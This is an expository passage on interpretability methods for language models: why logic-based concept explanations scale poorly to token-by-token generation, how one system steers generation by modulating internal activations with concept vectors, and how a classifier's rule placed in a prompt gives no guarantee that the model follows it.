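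None of these methods extracts a logical formula that explains why a language model wrote a particular text. Extracting one is possible in principle, because a language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) treats text generation as classification, with one class per token in the vocabulary.

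A LEN built on this idea would need a formula for every token, or 50,000 formulas for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A 300-token reply would involve 300 separate choices among them. Each formula would explain why the next token was "the" or "because", but a reader who wants to know why the reply recommends surgery would need an explanation of the whole reply.

Some systems do use concepts to *control* what a model writes. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) describes one that represents the desired concepts as a list of numbers, *z*, and uses it to adjust the generator's internal activity *h* in every block of the network:

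new *h* = (1 + *s*(*z*)) × *h* + *b*(*z*).

The functions *s* and *b* are small networks that learn how much to stretch and shift each number. The concepts have names, but they are linked to the words by learned arithmetic rather than by a formula a person can read.

De Santis and colleagues come closest to using logic. They take a rule from their classifier, such as "good food ∧ good service → good restaurant", put it in a language model's prompt, and tell the model to follow it when rating a restaurant and explaining the rating. Nothing forces the model to follow the rule, and if the explanation does match it, the model may only have repeated what was in its prompt.
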